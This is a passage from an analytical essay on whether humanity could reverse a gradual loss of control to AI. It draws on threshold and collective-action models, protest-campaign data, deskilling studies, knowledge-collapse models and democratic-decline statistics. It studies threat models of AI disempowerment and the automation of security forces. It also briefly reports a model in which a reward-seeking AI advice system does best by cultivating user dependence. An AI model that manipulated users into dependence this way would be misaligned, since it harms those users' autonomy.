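A failed attempt makes the next one harder because it shows everyone that the strength of the order, θ, is higher than it might have been. Nobody may ever try again. Angeletos and colleagues find that people may need much better private information before another attempt can happen. Calm periods, when no attack is possible, therefore alternate with tense ones, when a large attack could happen but need not. θ may determine whether the order eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts.

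Their basic model keeps θ constant, but if AI were steadily taking over more work, θ would rise while people waited. In the illustration, a movement that failed at *h* = 0.6 needed half the population. If people took ten years to regain their confidence and *h* had fallen to 0.4 by then, a new attempt would need three quarters. A premature attempt could therefore do lasting harm, but so could waiting for certainty, because θ would rise in the meantime.

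### Chains of individual thresholds

In the regime-change model, people differ only in what they know. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), modeled people who differ in how willing they are to act. Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join before they do. Workers who are easy to fire, for instance, usually have higher thresholds for joining a strike.

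In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

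In general, if *r*(*t*) is the proportion of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or less, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A small change in *F* can greatly change how many people join, even when there is no obvious gap in the thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. About four people end up rioting if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all of them do if it is 13.

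The ability to reverse a handover might end abruptly if we combine these chains with the earlier illustration. Suppose a protest movement always stalls at 45% of people because the next person will join only after 50% have. The movement succeeds at *h* = 0.7, where it needs 43%, but fails at *h* = 0.6, where it needs 50%, even though no one's opinions have changed. The loss need not be permanent, because one well-known person who joined early could restart the chain.

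Nobody can measure these thresholds well in advance. People may not know their own, and what someone tells a pollster may differ from what they do when the police arrive. (Experiments in which groups face a threshold of unknown size address a related problem, the difficulty of cooperating to avoid a danger whose position is uncertain.)

### Hidden opposition

People can also conceal what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that many people who dislike their government pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. In his model, people choose a public position based on how others will reward or punish it and how uncomfortable they feel expressing a false opinion. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one person's influence is too small to matter. When a minor event makes the opposition look a little larger, those who hate the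 government most start to support the opposition openly. This makes the opposition look larger still, so supporting it becomes safer for others.

Because people hide their views from one another, a revolution can surprise even the revolutionaries. In early 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, told close associates that the Shah would survive it. Khomeini's assistants were still looking in December for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April, but the Shah left Iran in January.

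Kuran chose these revolutions because they were surprising, so they don't show how often apparently stable governments are close to collapse. People may also be quiet because they are content. Still, the revolutions are a good reason to doubt that a lack of protest means people have passed a point of no return. For example, employees at a benefits office might all think its AI system makes bad decisions but approve them because their colleagues do. A single public resignation could then reveal that almost everyone wanted to change the system.

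AI could make such surprises rarer. If a government could use AI to infer private opinions from messages, purchases and movements, it would know what citizens were hiding from each other and would not have to repress most of them. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, detaining only the person with a threshold of 1 would prevent the riot.

### What popular campaigns have achieved

The best-known evidence on whether people can defeat a government by acting together comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory. *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, by the blogger cmarmitage, explains that nearly every nonviolent campaign with active and sustained participation by about 3.5% of the population achieved its aim.

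Bahrain's uprising, which began in 2011, is an exception because it drew more than 3.5% of the population and still failed. Most successful campaigns never reached that level, so reaching it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. It may not be a cause of success either, because people join a campaign when it already seems to be winning. The 3.5% figure also can't serve as an estimate of θ, because it counts only active participants, and a campaign of that size usually has many more sympathisers, some of whom work for the government.

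More recent campaigns have done worse. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) count 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 that sought to remove a country's leaders or win territorial independence. Of these, 91 (46%) succeeded. According to Nonviolence International's *From Social Media to the Frontline*, Chenoweth found that the success rate stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and has been below 34% since then. Violent campaigns did even worse. Chenoweth attributes much of the fall to a global drift toward authoritarian rule, in which governments have become better at adapting to mass protest.

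*Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page from Chenoweth's own research group at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010, a much gloomier figure. The two figures probably measure different things. A campaign that removes a president without bringing democracy may count as a success in one and a defeat in the other. The stricter standard is more relevant to people trying to win back influence from AI, since they would need institutions that kept working after the protest ended.

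The protests of 2024 and 2025 had mixed results. In Bangladesh, the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, but the killings increased public anger, and the prime minister fled in August. Young Nepalis brought down their government and chose an interim one over Discord, an online chat service. In Madagascar, protests against the president ended in a military coup. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people. Chenoweth and Cebul note that movements without leaders form quickly and are hard to suppress completely, but have trouble controlling violence and making promises in negotiations that opponents will believe.

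Crabtree and Holbein (2026) also dispute the older findings. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they re-examine Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis and say that some results were misreported in its favour and that others change under modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for thinking nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, though they don't find that nonviolence backfires. Their criticism concerns the comparison between the two methods. Many nonviolent campaigns did succeed, so it is still worth asking what made that possible.

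### When soldiers and workers refuse

Large crowds bring down a government that has an army when people the government relies on stop cooperating, not by physically removing it. Kuran notes that in early 1917 most observers thought a Russian revolution was impossible without the army's cooperation, and they believed the army was loyal to the Tsar. Then soldiers in Petrograd mutinied. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than even massive demonstrations. This makes sense because strikers withdraw something the regime needs, while demonstrators mainly show how many people might do so.

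Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways police forces and armies limit a government. If the government mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as an organisation or individually. Protest movements therefore try to win over members of the regime. Soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides if they expect to escape punishment, but a new democracy may want to put some of them on trial. Matthew Cebul, a coauthor of Chenoweth's, calls this the accountability-defections dilemma, according to the Ash Center's summary page for his *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*.

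Automation could remove the people whom a movement would try to persuade. Suppose, as another invented example, that a government falls if 30% of its security force refuses to obey. If machines that always obey replace a fraction *m* of the force, the share of the remaining humans who must refuse is 0.3/(1 − *m*). That share is 60% when half the force is automated and 100% when 70% is automated. Beyond that point, the government can stay in power even if every human refuses.

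This is the earlier formula with 1 − *m* in place of *h*, and the same doubts apply. Joining a mutiny is dangerous, so *c* is high. If *c* is 0.6, a mutiny fails once the government has automated more than a quarter of the force. A government could therefore become safe from its own soldiers long before machines outnumbered them.

Repression would also backfire less. When human police shoot at protesters, some officers may be horrified and refuse to continue. If automated weapons did the shooting, just as many people might take to the streets, but the weapons would keep firing. Protesters would expect this, so *c* would rise for them too.

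Workers lose power in the same way. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes labour in her interview with Qureshi as something valuable that almost everyone has and nobody can take from them. Anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon now needs many people to cooperate, which limits how abhorrent the project can be. Hadshar expects that limit to disappear if a small group can do the same work with AI.

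Machines would still depend for a time on some humans, such as the engineers who maintain them and the operators who choose their targets. If 500 technicians replace 50,000 soldiers, each technician has far more power to stop the system than each soldier had. A group of 500 can also coordinate more easily, but a government can watch them all closely and pay them extremely well. It would no longer need soldiers from every region and class, so the technicians might have little in common with the people protesting.

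Developers could instead build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, which would preserve part of this check without human soldiers. Someone would have to decide which orders are unlawful and prevent the government from changing that decision. Hadshar mentions that a well-meaning company might secretly design its systems to switch off if a government tried to seize power with them, but that audits for hidden loyalties, which protect against coups by companies, would also remove this safeguard.

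### Cheaper organising

AI may also help protesters. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a workshop of activists, technologists and social scientists held at Harvard in December 2025. Most participants thought that rejecting AI altogether would put movements at a serious disadvantage, since authoritarian governments already use it for surveillance and disinformation. They saw AI as a way to analyse large amounts of information, automate repetitive work and keep in touch with supporters. The Ash Center's *AI and Democracy Movements Project* lists other costly tasks AI might perform, such as mapping who holds power, gauging public opinion and coaching organisers on strategy.

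In the regime-change model, even a moderate reduction in cost would help a lot. If better legal advice, safer communication and quicker strike payments lowered *c* from 0.6 to 0.5, the smallest *h* at which action could succeed would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Hadshar thinks the majority could even become much more powerful than in the past if AI tools let large numbers of people coordinate quickly. She also warns that such tools would help people planning a coup.

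How much these tools would lower *c* is uncertain. Most of the tasks on those lists save organisers' time, whereas *c* is the cost to each participant, such as losing a job or going to prison. Being able to write to a million people in an afternoon does not make it safer for them to strike. The workshop's conclusions are also informed opinion, without measurements of whether movements that use AI win more often.

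The participants agreed that AI can't replace personal relationships, and some feared that relying on it would weaken them. Chenoweth and colleagues cite research finding that movements with deep roots in their communities mobilise more people and are more likely to succeed. Relationships also matter in the models, because someone deciding whether to strike needs to believe that others will, and a promise from a colleague of ten years is better evidence of that than a message from a stranger.

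Cheap AI makes messages from strangers even weaker evidence of support. Chenoweth and colleagues ask whether activists should flood legislators with AI-generated letters from supposed constituents. If many did, legislators would stop trusting such letters, and so would other citizens trying to judge a cause's support. A government could fake support for itself in the same way. Granovetter's chains depend on people seeing that others have really joined, so organisers might have to rely more on signs that are hard to fake, such as an empty workplace or a crowd in a square.

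## Whether the feedback loops produce a tipping point

How many people must act together depends on how much control people still hold, and the loops between the economy, the state and culture affect how fast that control changes. In his exchange with Krueger, Davidson asked why these loops should reduce human control rather than preserve it, if the three systems reinforce one another and all start out in good condition.

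A reinforcing loop can run upward or downward. Voters with money and reliable news can elect a government that protects wages and a free press, which keeps the voters prosperous and informed. If the press fails first, the damage can spread through the same links to wages and elections. Krueger thought the loops could easily run downward. He worried most that people would come to believe they should hand over as much power to AI as possible, as fast as possible. Davidson granted that ordinary economic competition could shift culture toward this belief even while people kept their wealth. In that case, competition starts the decline, and the loops either resist it or speed it up.

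### A small model

An invented equation shows how the same loops can do both:

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(*r* · *h* − *d*)

The left side is the yearly change in *h*, the human share of control. The pressure to delegate is *d*, and the strength of human correction is *r*, which the equation multiplies by *h* because people with more control can correct more. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) keeps the share between 0 and 1. The share rises when *r* · *h* is greater than *d* and falls when *r* · *h* is smaller, so the tipping point is *d*/*r*.

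With *r* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.10, the tipping point is 0.40. A society at *h* = 0.50 gains control, at first by about 0.6 percentage points a year. If cheaper AI then raises *d* to 0.15, the tipping point moves to 0.60, and the same society, still at *h* = 0.50, starts losing control at the same speed.

This partly answers Davidson. A good starting share protects people only while the pressure stays low enough, and better AI is likely to raise the pressure. If *d* is greater than *r*, no starting share is safe. But if institutions strengthen correction as fast as AI strengthens the pressure, the tipping point doesn't move.

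A society that falls below the tipping point can still recover, but how long it has depends on the remedy it uses. At *d* = 0.15, the share takes about 11 years to fall from 0.50 to 0.40. Until then, people can start a recovery by bringing the pressure back to 0.10, perhaps by making firms liable for automated decisions. After that they need a stronger remedy. Cutting the pressure to 0.05 would work until the share falls to 0.20, after about 25 years.

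A different equation has no tipping point at all:

d*h*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *h*) − *d* · *h*

Here people take back a fixed fraction *c* of what AI controls each year, however little they control themselves. A constitution might require officials to do this, for example. With *c* = 0.25, *h* settles at 0.71 when *d* is 0.10 and at about 0.63 when *d* is 0.15, wherever it starts. Rising pressure lowers *h* steadily, and *h* recovers if the pressure eases. If *c* is zero, *h* shrinks by the same proportion each year. At *d* = 0.05 it halves about every 14 years, whether it starts at 0.8 or 0.2. A steady decline can therefore take *h* as low as a tipping point would, even though there is no level at which the direction changes.

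The two equations differ in whether people get worse at correcting the decline as they lose control. People probably do get worse at it to some extent, but there is a tipping point only if the effect is strong enough, and nobody has measured its strength for society as a whole.

*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) finds the same two possibilities in a model of how people and AI systems learn from each other. With moderate dependence on AI and active correction, such as data curation, the system settles at an acceptable level and recovers from small shocks. With heavy dependence and weak correction, people contribute less, AI models increasingly learn from AI output, and the system settles into a state with little diversity.

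### When reliance follows performance

The most detailed models cover the loop in which people lose skill as they rely on AI and rely on it more as they lose skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who faces many similar tasks and gives a fraction *p* of them to AI. The learner's skill, measured from 0 to 1, rises with practice and falls with disuse.

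If a learner always delegates the same share of tasks, *p*, there is no tipping point, though the learner may still lose a lot of skill. Skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ measures how strongly skill decays. With Δ = 2, a learner who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and one who delegates half ends up with 0.33.

The result changes if learners delegate more whenever AI does better than they do. They then end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation, depending on where they start. Suppose AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.5. With Δ = 2, the learner keeps improving if they delegate less than a third of tasks at the start. If AI's skill rises to 0.8, even a learner with a skill of 0.8 must start by delegating less than about 11% of tasks to keep improving, and the learner at 0.5 must start lower still. Better AI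 moves this boundary, much as higher pressure moved the tipping point in the small model.

With better AI, the loss also goes unnoticed for longer, because assisted work continues to look better than unassisted work. Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations, including one in which learners pick up something from AI's answers, and still found two outcomes. But all the variations let reliance respond to performance. If a school fixes how much its pupils may use AI, reliance can no longer respond in this way and there is no tipping point.

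### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a number on the level of AI capability at which skill collapses. They write human skill as *H*, but *S* is clearer here because *h* already means the human share of control. If *D* is the fraction of tasks people delegate, their equations are

d*S*/d*t* = α(*S* + ε)(1 − *S*)(1 − *D*) − β*SD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *S*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

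The first equation assumes that people need some skill to learn more, learn only by practising, and forget what they don't use. They learn at rate α and forget at rate β. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even if they have no skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI's capability *K* exceeds their own skill, and also when others delegate, as measured by the population's average delegation *D̄*. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

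Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI capability (*K*). On average, people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. AI was unavailable in about 5% of the steps. When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, 0.162 when *K* was 0.90, and 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near *K* = 0.85, so they call this the critical threshold.

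The equations alone do not produce a collapse at 0.85. Without random variation, full skill with no delegation is a stable state at every *K* below 1. In the paper's supplementary results, people who start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2% of tasks stay near full skill until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to random variation, which pushes some individuals across the boundary early.

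The threshold must also depend on how skilled people are at the start. In the simulations γ and δ are equal, so a person with a skill of 0.8 whose peers delegate 10% of their tasks starts delegating more once *K* is above 0.7. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park and colleagues varied the rates and the range of tasks AI could do, but they did not vary the starting skill in those tests. A profession whose members started at 0.95 might remain safe even with considerably better AI.

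To estimate *K* for real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on professional tests by the score of human experts, and cap the result at 1. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, hitting the cap on two of the four tests. If test scores were a good measure of *K*, people would have passed the threshold years ago, and the more important value would now be 1, at which their model predicts complete dependence from any starting point. But an AI system that passes a medical exam cannot yet do everything a doctor does, and Park and colleagues accept that such scores may overstate competence at real work.

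### What the data can support

Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting, β, for pupils, endoscopists, people who navigate by GPS, and airline pilots. For each group, they chose the β that reproduced a single measured decline. One unknown can always be adjusted to fit one data point, so these fits do not test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. For pilots, they also treated a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% loss of skill.

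The data for schools were more extensive. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, supplied 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in these scores and did better than two statistical alternatives on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

This fit used only the first equation, with each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. When delegation is set from outside the model, skill has a single resting level, as it does for Huang and Vishnoi's learner with a fixed *p*. A good fit is therefore no evidence for or against a tipping point, which requires the second equation. Internet adoption is also a poor proxy for delegation to AI, and changes in curricula or the Covid pandemic might explain some of the decline.

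Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. They are right, because the model's assumptions make a collapse possible, and the simulations show where it happens if those assumptions hold.

The simulations support regular practice more clearly. At *K* = 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305. That is still far below the 0.8 they started with, so it doesn't justify the paper's statement that such a rule preserves the majority of human capability. Final skill passed one half only when the requirement was raised to 40%. AI failures also helped, because each one made people practise. When AI failed a quarter of the time, people ended up with 2.7 times as much skill as when it never failed.

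### Would the loss be permanent?

Park and colleagues also argue that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. In their supplement, skill would take about 2,000 time units to rise from zero to one half after people stopped using AI, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

Their first equation gives a much shorter time. If delegation stays at zero, it becomes d*S*/d*t* = α(*S* + ε)(1 − *S*), and the time from zero to one half is

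[ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01)] / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

The model's equation gives a recovery time of about 92 units from zero skill. The paper's figure of 2,000 equals 1/(αε), or 100/α, which assumes people keep learning at their slow initial rate. But in this model people learn faster as they gain skill. The paper's main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, close to the equation's result when skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

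If each time unit is a month and people delegate everything for ten years, the paper's standard rate of forgetting (β = 0.03) reduces their skill from 1 to about 0.03. Without AI, they would regain half of full skill in about five and a half years rather than centuries, though that is still a long time for a hospital.

Keeping delegation at zero would be difficult. People with little skill have a strong reason to use AI again, and in the second equation delegation spreads quickly once a few of them do. At *K* = 0.9, the people in this example would have to keep AI out for about nine years, until their skill reached 0.9, before they could allow it back without delegation growing again. Someone would have to enforce that ban while every hospital or firm that broke it did better work than its rivals. The loss in this model is therefore permanent only if people can't agree to stop delegating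 or won't accept worse work during the ban. These are the two weaker of the three meanings of "irreversible".

The equation may be too optimistic when applied to a whole profession, because it assumes that people can practise. A country without experienced surgeons has no one to teach new ones. Park and colleagues allow for this by varying ε, and they recommend keeping up training programmes, apprenticeships and documentation.

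### What studies of lost skill have found

The estimate for pupils comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high school mathematics. As Park and colleagues report it, pupils practised with GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions and then took an exam without it. Those with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised without AI. Scores did not fall for another group, whose version gave hints but no direct answers. The experiment is good evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. But the pupils with unrestricted access may have failed to learn the skill rather than lost it, and a single exam can't show whether the gap lasts.

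Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who already had the skill. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it for other examinations. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist.

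A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in the patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the medical evidence and concludes that studies like this one do not establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

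| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After both groups stopped using it, neither differed significantly from its starting point. But the study can't exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

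Other research suggests that doctors can learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though it compared only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring.

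In colonoscopy, AI marks possible growths on the screen, while the doctor still steers the instrument and looks for growths. A pupil who copies an answer from GPT-4 does much less of the task. That may be why the results differ, and this explanation fits the models, in which skill depends on how much people still practise.

None of these studies could have detected a tipping point, because none followed people who began with different levels of skill and reliance for long enough to see whether they diverged. Huang and Vishnoi propose this kind of test. Their model predicts that two learners who start close together but on opposite sides of the boundary will end up far apart, while two on the same side will end up alike.

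### What a whole community knows

Someone who forgets something can usually ask somebody else, but not if everyone has stopped learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the knowledge that a community shares. In the model, people learn in order to solve their own problems and add to public knowledge as a by-product, as when a programmer fixes a fault and posts the solution. Good personal advice from AI gives them less reason to learn. Public knowledge then goes out of date faster than people replace it, which makes learning even less useful.

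In this model, a tipping point exists only if people respond very strongly to changes in the reward for learning, with an elasticity above 4, so that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than about 4%. Suppose public knowledge is already scarce and then falls to a quarter of its level. The reward for learning halves, while the effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 2, people still make a quarter of their earlier effort, which is more than the sixteenth needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they make only a thirty-second of it, and knowledge keeps falling toward zero.

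When the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is below 4, more accurate AI lowers public knowledge smoothly. Above 4, more accurate AI raises the level of knowledge a community needs to avoid collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy the community collapses however much knowledge it starts with. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a weaker response where professional standards guarantee a minimum of learning. Medical students, for example, can't skip three years of training when a new AI system comes out.

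Some evidence suggests that AI use reduces contributions to public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for help. This supports one link in the loop but gives little information about the elasticity.

In this model, returning AI to its earlier accuracy is not enough for recovery. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes pausing AI that gives personal advice until public knowledge is back above the tipping point, then permanently capping the AI's accuracy.

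Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical generations that never overlap, and argues that including older people would change its results on stability. The criticism is reasonable because retired engineers who teach apprentices could preserve knowledge through a period when few young people chose to learn. They would delay a collapse for as long as they lived, and might prevent one if the young started learning again in time.

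AI might also produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension of their model, where public knowledge no longer falls to zero even if people make no effort. Public knowledge could then remain extensive while people understood less and less of it.

### Skill and control

This last case shows why skill can't be used as a measure of *h*. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. Few airline passengers can fly a plane, but through their governments they can ground a fleet. People can also have skill without control, like the engineers of an occupied country who still run its power stations.

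People can even lose control without losing any skill. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who follows an AI system's advice some of the time. Messages that encourage dependence raise the fraction of advice the person follows, and that fraction declines when the messages stop. As the fraction rises, the person can guarantee less of what they want, although their goals and abilities stay the same.

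If the messages encourage dependence at a constant rate, the fraction settles at the same level wherever it starts, so this loop has no tipping point. But a change in the AI system's best strategy can still cause a sudden shift. In one of Oberman's examples, a system that gets a reward for each approved answer does best by simply answering if a session lasts 15 rounds, but by building dependence first if it lasts 16. This threshold depends on the length of the session, so measuring the person's skill or current share of control would not reveal it.

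Skill still matters to the loops because people need some of it to notice and correct AI's mistakes. In the small model, losing that skill would lower *r* and so raise the tipping point. If a country's correction weakened from 0.25 to 0.20 while *d* stayed at 0.10, its tipping point would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. Which skills a country loses matters more than how many. It could lose most of its translators with little effect on *r*, but losing a few hundred people who can audit AI systems might lower *r* a great deal.

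## How often past losses of power were reversed

Nobody has measured how strongly people would correct a loss of control to AI, but people have often lost power to other people, and some of them regained it. The best data are on democratic decline, in which citizens lose influence over their government. Other groups, such as English kings, lost their power permanently.

*h* did not fall in any of these cases, because influence only passed from some people to others. History is therefore more direct evidence about whether most people can win influence back from a powerful minority than about whether humanity could win it back from AI.

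### Few democracies survive a decline

Most of the numbers come from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of thousands of country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on fair elections, free speech, freedom of association and similar criteria. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used the index to find every substantial decline that began in a democracy between 1900 and 2019. A decline starts when the score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts as substantial only if the total drop reaches 0.10. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is therefore excluded.

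They found 96 declines in 64 countries, 84 of which had ended by 2019. Democracy survived in only 19 of the 84, or 23%. In the other 65, the country became an autocracy. An autocracy that still held multiparty elections counted only if it lasted for at least one election or five years. But in a typical year, only about 2% of the democracies that were not already in decline entered one.

Democracies with strong courts and a long democratic past were more likely to survive a decline. Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but no more likely to survive once they had. This is only a correlation across countries, but it gives little support to the hope that people who grow rich while losing influence could use their wealth to win that influence back.

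### Many come back after breaking down

Boese and colleagues do not examine what happened after the breakdown, but Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) do in *When Autocratization is Reversed*. They count a "turnaround" when a decline of at least 0.10 on the index is followed by a recovery of at least 0.10 that begins no more than five years after the decline ends.

Of 204 declines that ended between 1900 and 2022, 98 (48%) became turnarounds. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 (70%) have done so. In 93% of turnarounds, the country finished within 0.10 of its old score or well above it. The version of the paper published in 2025, which calls turnarounds "U-turns", gives slightly higher rates of 52% overall and 73% for the last 30 years, according to Jezebel's *Study*.

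The two findings are compatible because a democracy can break down and then recover. According to a January 2025 V-Dem policy brief, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines since 1994 with a known outcome, and then returned in a little over half of those 41. Democracy therefore either survived or came back in about 30 of the 49 cases. Boese and colleagues' method would count only the eight in which it never broke down as successes.

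The studies also cover different groups of countries. Boese and colleagues include only democracies, while more than half of Nord and colleagues' turnarounds began in autocracies. A country can fall from 0.40 to 0.20, climb back to 0.40 and count as fully recovered without ever having been a democracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that 36 of the 68 turnarounds that restored a country's old score started and ended outside democracy.

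They also found that among countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, most recoveries before 1994 lasted at least five years. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

| Question | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did a declining democracy avoid breaking down? | 84 declines, 1900–2019 | 23% |
| Did a declining country of any kind begin to recover within five years? | 204 declines, 1900–2022 | 48% |
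| Did it do so since the mid-1990s? | 46 declines | 70% |
| Did a restored democracy hold for five years? | Recoveries since 1994 | About 10% |

Whether Zambia counts as a reversal depends on how reversal is defined. Nord and colleagues use it as their opening example of a turnaround because the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema unexpectedly defeated an increasingly autocratic president in 2021. Bianchi and colleagues consider the recovery stalled, since Hichilema's government has stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. They argue that new leaders often keep the extra powers their predecessors collected. People who took power back from AI systems might do the same, leaving most citizens with no more influence than before.

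### Do deeper or longer declines recover less often?

If there were a point of no return, countries might stop recovering once a decline had become long or deep enough. V-Dem's policy brief reports a similar pattern for the length of a decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has broken down and then regained its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. In successful cases, the recovery began after about six years on average. V-Dem concludes that reversal becomes close to impossible after a decade.

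This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An opposition that fails for ten years may have been weak from the beginning, in which case the long decline is a sign of weakness, not its cause. The five-year rule also excludes late recoveries. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and ended in 1983, but it does not count as a turnaround because the gap between decline and recovery was six years. Nord and colleagues name Chile under Augusto Pinochet as a durable autocracy, yet Chile returned to democracy in 1990. A country that "did not recover" in these statistics may have recovered late rather than passed a point of no return.

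There is less evidence on the depth of declines. In an average turnaround, a country loses 0.24 on the index in about three years, stays near the bottom for more than two, and then takes nearly four to climb back. Including the time near the bottom, regaining the old level takes about twice as long as losing it. In the seven turnarounds that were only partial, the declines were much deeper, averaging 0.42 over 5.6 years.

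That difference follows partly from the definitions. A turnaround requires a country to regain at least 0.10, and a partial recovery must end at least 0.10 short of the old score, so only countries that lost at least 0.20 could count as partial recoveries. Nord and colleagues also do not compare the depth of declines that turned around with the depth of those that didn't. A deep fall does not rule out recovery, since in 93 of the 98 turnarounds the country was an autocracy at its lowest point, and in 67 it was a closed autocracy, the most repressive category.

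How a country lost its democracy may matter more. Nord and colleagues suggest that a short-lived coup is fairly easy to reverse, because parliament and the courts keep most of their staff and experience and can resume work. Rebuilding should take longer when a government slowly dismantles institutions or turns them to its own purposes, and gradual disempowerment would be more like this slower process.

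### Hungary after Orbán

Hungary is a good test because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed it for 16 years. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used that majority to write a new constitution. The party also greatly extended the list of "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, and gave loyal officials terms that would outlast the next government.

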